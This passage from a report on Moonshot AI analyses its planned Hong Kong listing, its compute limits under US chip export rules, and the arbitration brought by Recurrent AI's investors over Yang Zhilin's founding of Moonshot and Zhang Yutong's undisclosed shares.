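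China Money Network put the target at $3 billion, while Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, reported that Moonshot was considering $5 billion. A week later, Moonshot was reportedly considering a Shanghai listing as well. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed this to Moonshot's need for cash and the crowded queue of companies in Hong Kong. According to the October report in the Hong Kong Commercial Daily, Moonshot would list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. All of these reports rely on unnamed sources, and the timetable still depends on regulators.

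### What could lower the value

Moonshot doesn't have enough computing power to serve its customers. It suspended new consumer subscriptions days after K3's launch because demand was too high, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly eyes IPO after Kimi K3 success forces cap*. The shortage limits revenue just when investors are paying for fast growth. People who can't subscribe to Kimi can go to a competitor or to another company that hosts the same model.

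US rules make the shortage harder to fix. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have got around this by renting chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the US has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That month, the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all. Such a delay would be serious for Moonshot because its leading model might be out of date within months.

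In July a White House official also accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and repeated an earlier allegation of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment. In talks with the US that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

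The chip accusation is probably more dangerous for shareholders than the distillation one. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. If Moonshot were found to have used restricted chips, Washington would have a reason to impose tougher measures, which could end the talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Those deals are one of the few ways for Moonshot to serve more customers without finding more chips of its own. Constantin points out that export controls have so far not restricted capital, and Goldman Sachs is among the banks working on the listing, but that could change too.

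The angel investors would still be well ahead after a large fall in Moonshot's valuation. If the company listed at $25 billion, the hypothetical 5% stake would be worth about $340 million, or 23 times its cost, while investors who came in at $35 billion or $50 billion would have lost money. A long delay in listing may be a bigger worry for an early fund, which needs a way to turn its shares into cash. Moonshot also still has to settle with Recurrent AI's other investors.

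## The dispute with Recurrent AI's other investors

When a founder leaves a company, its venture investors keep their shares, but those shares may be worth much less. Investment contracts therefore often require founders to work full time for the company and forbid them to start another. A founder who wants to leave anyway needs a waiver, which is an investor's written consent to something the contract forbids. Investors can ask for something in return, such as shares in the founder's new company.

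Recurrent AI received shares in Moonshot, but most of its investors say that Yang didn't get their consent in time, and that he and Zhang Yutao enriched themselves at Recurrent AI's expense. Yang denies wrongdoing, and no tribunal has ruled on the allegations.

### Yang's account of the split

Yang said in a December 2024 WeChat post that he and Recurrent AI's chief executive, Chen Qicong, had reached their agreement in February 2023. Beijing Business Today quotes him as saying that the board later approved the split in a resolution signed by every director, including those the outside investors had appointed. The two companies also signed a contract that covered Recurrent AI's shareholding and their future cooperation, and released Yang and Zhang Yutao from their duty to work full time.

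Recurrent AI got 9.5% of Moonshot's original shares, which later funding rounds diluted, and paid nothing for them. A person close to Moonshot told the newspaper that Recurrent AI received the shares at once and was free to sell them.

Yang also said he gave up half of his Recurrent AI shares for nothing, according to DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026). He said he helped Recurrent AI sell some of its Moonshot shares when the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 left it short of cash. If so, Recurrent AI now has less than its original 9.5% and made money from an arrangement it now attacks, which Yang's lawyers could use against it.

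Leida Finance's *估值升至500亿美元* (2026) reports that Yang, Chen and Zhang Yutao each own 27.19% of Recurrent AI's Beijing affiliate. Yang says he gave up half of his shares, so it would be odd for his stake to equal Chen's. But the investors' shares are probably in a separate holding company, so the affiliate's records can't confirm or refute his account.

### The missing waivers

In November 2024 five Recurrent AI investors filed for arbitration at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre. People familiar with the case said the complaint was that Yang and Zhang Yutao had founded Moonshot and begun raising money before they had the investors' waivers. Arbitration is private, so the claim itself isn't public.

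Yang's point about the board doesn't fully answer this complaint. A director votes on behalf of the company, while a waiver gives up a right that belongs to an individual investor. An investor's representative on the board could approve the split while the investor kept its right to object, unless the contracts treated board approval as a waiver. Yang says he completed every step the contracts required, but the contracts are not public either.

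The timing is also awkward for Yang. Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu), the managing partner of GSR Ventures and the leading public critic of the split, says the board signed only in January 2024. By then Moonshot had completed two funding rounds and launched Kimi. Yang and Zhu could both be right, because Chen may have agreed in February 2023 and the board eleven months later.

Moonshot raised about $1 billion the month after the board signed, going by Zhu's date for the signing. Investors putting in that much money usually want old claims resolved first, which may explain why the paperwork was finally done in January.

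In common-law systems such as Hong Kong's, a company can generally give valid approval to something that has already happened if the people approving it know the important facts. Much of the argument has therefore been about what Recurrent AI's directors and shareholders knew about Zhang Yutong.

### The five claimants

English-language reports name the claimants differently, mostly because of translation. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* gives the firms' English names, which match the Chinese names in Beijing Business Today. TechNode's *Moonshot AI 3 billion valuation overshadowed by legal dispute* (2024) transliterates three of the Chinese names instead.

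| Claimant | Chinese name | Name in TechNode | Known investment in Recurrent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSR Ventures | 金沙江创投 | GSR Ventures | Series A |
| Eminence Ventures | 靖亚资本 | Jingya Capital | Series A |
| WestSummit Capital | 华山资本 | Huashan Capital | Series A |
| Boyu Capital | 博裕资本 | Boyu Capital | December 2021 round |
| Zoo Capital | 万物资本 | Wanyu Capital | Round unclear |

Caixin Global names 5Y Capital as a claimant, but this is probably an error in its machine-generated summary. 5Y is a different firm and is not on the Chinese list. Sun lists HongShan as a claimant, which is probably also wrong, since none of the three fuller lists includes it.

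TechNode says the five claimants were among seven investors in Recurrent AI. The Gunderson Dettmer notice and MergerLinks together name six of them, and Zoo Capital is the seventh. ZhenFund and HongShan did not file claims, and they were the only two of the seven to invest directly in Moonshot's angel round.

Pandaily lists Recurrent AI as a sixth applicant, while Beijing Business Today mentions only the investors. Either way, Recurrent AI's lawyers were pursuing the case by March 2026. This is surprising because Yang says the company's chief executive agreed to the split, and Yang and Zhang Yutao are still directors of its holding company. It is unclear who at Recurrent AI decided to support the claim.

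### Zhang Yutong's shares

Zhang Yutong joined GSR Ventures in 2011, invested in Recurrent AI in 2016 and became a managing partner in 2020, according to TechNode. Zhu says Zhang received 9 million Moonshot shares on the day the company was founded, about 14% of the original shares. That implies a total of about 64 million, so Recurrent AI's 9.5% stake was about 6 million shares. If Zhu is right, Zhang received about 50% more shares than Recurrent AI, the company Yang was leaving.

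Zhu's argument rests on fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put the interests of the people one acts for ahead of one's own. As a GSR partner, Zhang Yutong owed this duty to the investors in GSR's funds. As a Recurrent AI director, she also owed it to the company, or as Zhu puts it, to its shareholders. Zhu says she should have disclosed her Moonshot shares on the day she got them and stayed out of the board's decision. He says she instead signed the resolution without disclosing her stake, which he thinks could make the resolution invalid.

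He also says GSR dismissed her for hiding the shares. Reports in April 2024 had said she left to pursue her own career plans.

The person close to Moonshot called Zhu's account a "word game". Zhang Yutong earns her shares gradually over four years by staying and meeting performance targets. Yang defended the shares as pay for her work as a co-founder.

Vesting is a good answer to the charge that she got the shares for nothing, but it doesn't address the charge that she hid them. Someone who will receive 14% of a company if a deal goes through has an interest in that deal before any shares vest. DoNews reports that the business outlet Yicai made a similar criticism in 2024, saying that Yang had explained why the shares made commercial sense but had not fully answered the questions about disclosure.

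The timing of her move further weakens the reply. TechNode reports that she played a pivotal role in Moonshot's $1 billion round in February 2024, when she was still a GSR partner. After she left GSR that April, Moonshot said she had not officially taken a job with the company. If both reports are right, she was helping Moonshot raise money while GSR employed her. This might have been acceptable if her partners had known about her shares, but Zhu says they didn't.

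Under Zhu's rule that directors with a conflict must not vote, Yang and Zhang Yutao should not have signed the resolution either, yet Yang cites every director's signature in his defence. The two men's conflict is different because everyone on the board presumably knew that they were founding Moonshot.

In December 2024 Zhu offered to drop his claims against Yang and the other founders. He said he mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong and didn't care about the shares. She is not known to have commented publicly on the allegations.

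### Was she still a director?

Zhu's account requires Zhang Yutong to have been on Recurrent AI's board in January 2024. But in an October 2026 story, republished by AsiaOne as *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026), Reuters reported that she resigned as a director in 2022. If she left the board entirely that year, she could not have signed the resolution as a director.

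A few explanations could reconcile the two accounts. Recurrent AI has a holding company and at least one Chinese affiliate, so she may have left one board and stayed on another. Or she may have signed for GSR as a shareholder, and Zhu may have loosely described this as signing a board resolution. One of the dates may also be wrong. Neither side has published the resolution, which would settle the question.

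If she did leave in 2022, the case against the resolution is much weaker, because a former director's private interests don't normally invalidate a board's vote. She would still have the same duty to GSR's investors. Her departure wouldn't contradict Yang's claim that every director signed, but the claim would no longer include her.

### The 2026 letter and the settlement talks

The arbitration moved slowly. By late February 2025 both sides had paid their fees and the tribunal was in place, according to TechNode's *Moonshot arbitration case advances amid ongoing disputes* (2025). Yang had offered to give up some of his shares, but fewer than the investors expected.

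On 11 March 2026 Recurrent AI's lawyers wrote to Moonshot's investors with new allegations. The letter, which Reuters saw, alleges that in April 2023 someone moved servers holding vital language-model data from Recurrent AI to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission, and that in September 2024 other important data was deleted on Zhang Yutao's instructions. The lawyers gave no evidence for either allegation in the letter, and Reuters could not check them.

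These charges are more serious than starting a company without a waiver. If Moonshot began with Recurrent AI's data, Recurrent AI could claim that some of its property went into Moonshot's models. The alleged deletion in September 2024 came only two months before the arbitration began, so the claimants might argue that it destroyed evidence. But the lawyers were writing for one side, to people with a financial interest in a quick settlement, and without evidence their letter mainly shows what Recurrent AI is prepared to allege.

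The letter also says Recurrent AI and its investors are considering a separate case against Zhang Yutong in the Cayman Islands. TechNode had mentioned possible legal action against her a year earlier.

In October 2026, people familiar with the dispute told Reuters that Moonshot's executives were in talks to settle before the company's planned listing. The sources didn't know whether a deal was close, and no settlement appears to have been announced since. One source did not expect the dispute to jeopardise the listing but said it could complicate the process, because new shareholders would want to know who owns what.

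### What the claimants are asking for

Recurrent AI and its investors want compensation equal to another 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. Added to the 9.5% Recurrent AI has already received, this makes 20%. They may have started from the view that Recurrent AI deserved a fifth of the new company, though no report explains how they arrived at the figure.

One person told Reuters that the 10.5% could be worth more than $700 million at a $30 billion valuation. That is 2.3% of Moonshot today (0.7 ÷ 30). If 10.5% of the original shares is now 2.3% of the company, all the original shares make up about 22% (2.3 ÷ 10.5). New shares for investors and staff account for the rest.

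This provides a check on the dilution estimate in the previous section. With the same method, and adding the angel round's estimated 10%, the original shares come to 24% to 27% of the company, depending on whether the July 2026 round is included. New shares for staff could easily explain the small gap. At the later $50 billion valuation, the claim would be worth a little over $1 billion.

By the same arithmetic, Recurrent AI's 9.5% stake is worth about $630 million, if it hasn't sold any. That is more than six times the nearly $100 million that Recurrent AI reportedly raised from all its investors. So the claimants have probably already gained a lot from Yang's departure, at least on paper. It is hard to believe that a sales-software company would have been worth as much if he had stayed.

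Whether 9.5% was fair depends partly on when work on Moonshot began. Zhu says Recurrent AI had developed it as an internal project for more than two years. If that is right, Recurrent AI's investors paid for much of the early work and 9.5% looks low. Yang says he decided to found Moonshot only at the end of 2022. On that account, Recurrent AI got a generous share of a company it had done little to build. Zhu's two years may include Recurrent AI's earlier work on large models such as Pangu, which was not the same thing as Moonshot.

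Outside observers were similarly divided in 2024. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told Beijing Business Today that investors who had missed out were using the rules to pressure a founder. Guan Heng, a partner at Zifeng Capital, replied in effect that fund managers have to protect the people whose money they invest. The claimants may have a valid contractual right and still be using it mainly because Moonshot became so valuable.

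### ZhenFund's position

ZhenFund led Recurrent AI's Series A alongside three of the firms now in arbitration, and later invested in Moonshot, which those firms apparently did not. ZhenFund is not among the reported claimants. TechNode quotes industry insiders as saying that several investors backed Yang again because they had confidence in him, while GSR and others "did not keep pace".

Owning shares in both Recurrent AI and Moonshot changes what an investor can gain or lose from the dispute. Suppose two funds each own 10% of Recurrent AI, whose only valuable asset is its $630 million of Moonshot shares, so each fund's stake is worth $63 million. The second fund also owns $150 million of Moonshot shares directly.

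If the founders gave Recurrent AI another $700 million of their own shares, each fund would gain $70 million. But if the dispute cut Moonshot's value by 20%, the first fund would lose about $13 million and the second about $43 million, so the second has more to lose from a long dispute.

If the settlement compensates the claimants rather than Recurrent AI, a fund that did not join them gets nothing. If Moonshot pays by issuing new shares, every existing shareholder is diluted by about 2%, which would cost the second fund only $3 million or $4 million. Yang's earlier offer to give up shares suggests that the founders would pay, but the terms under discussion in 2026 are not public.

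ZhenFund's stakes are unknown, so whether it would gain or lose overall cannot be determined from these figures, nor can its reason for staying out of the case. It would have been awkward for ZhenFund to argue that Yang had no right to start Moonshot after helping to fund the company, but the firm doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the dispute. It is also unclear whether ZhenFund signed a waiver in 2023, or received the lawyers' letter in 2026 as one of Moonshot's investors.

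ZhenFund had interests on both sides of the original split. It owned shares in Recurrent AI, so it benefited if Recurrent AI got more of Moonshot, but as a new Moonshot investor it also wanted the founders to keep enough shares to stay motivated. Lead investors often get a board seat, so a ZhenFund representative may have been among the directors who signed the resolution. None of the reports accuses ZhenFund of hiding its investment in Moonshot.
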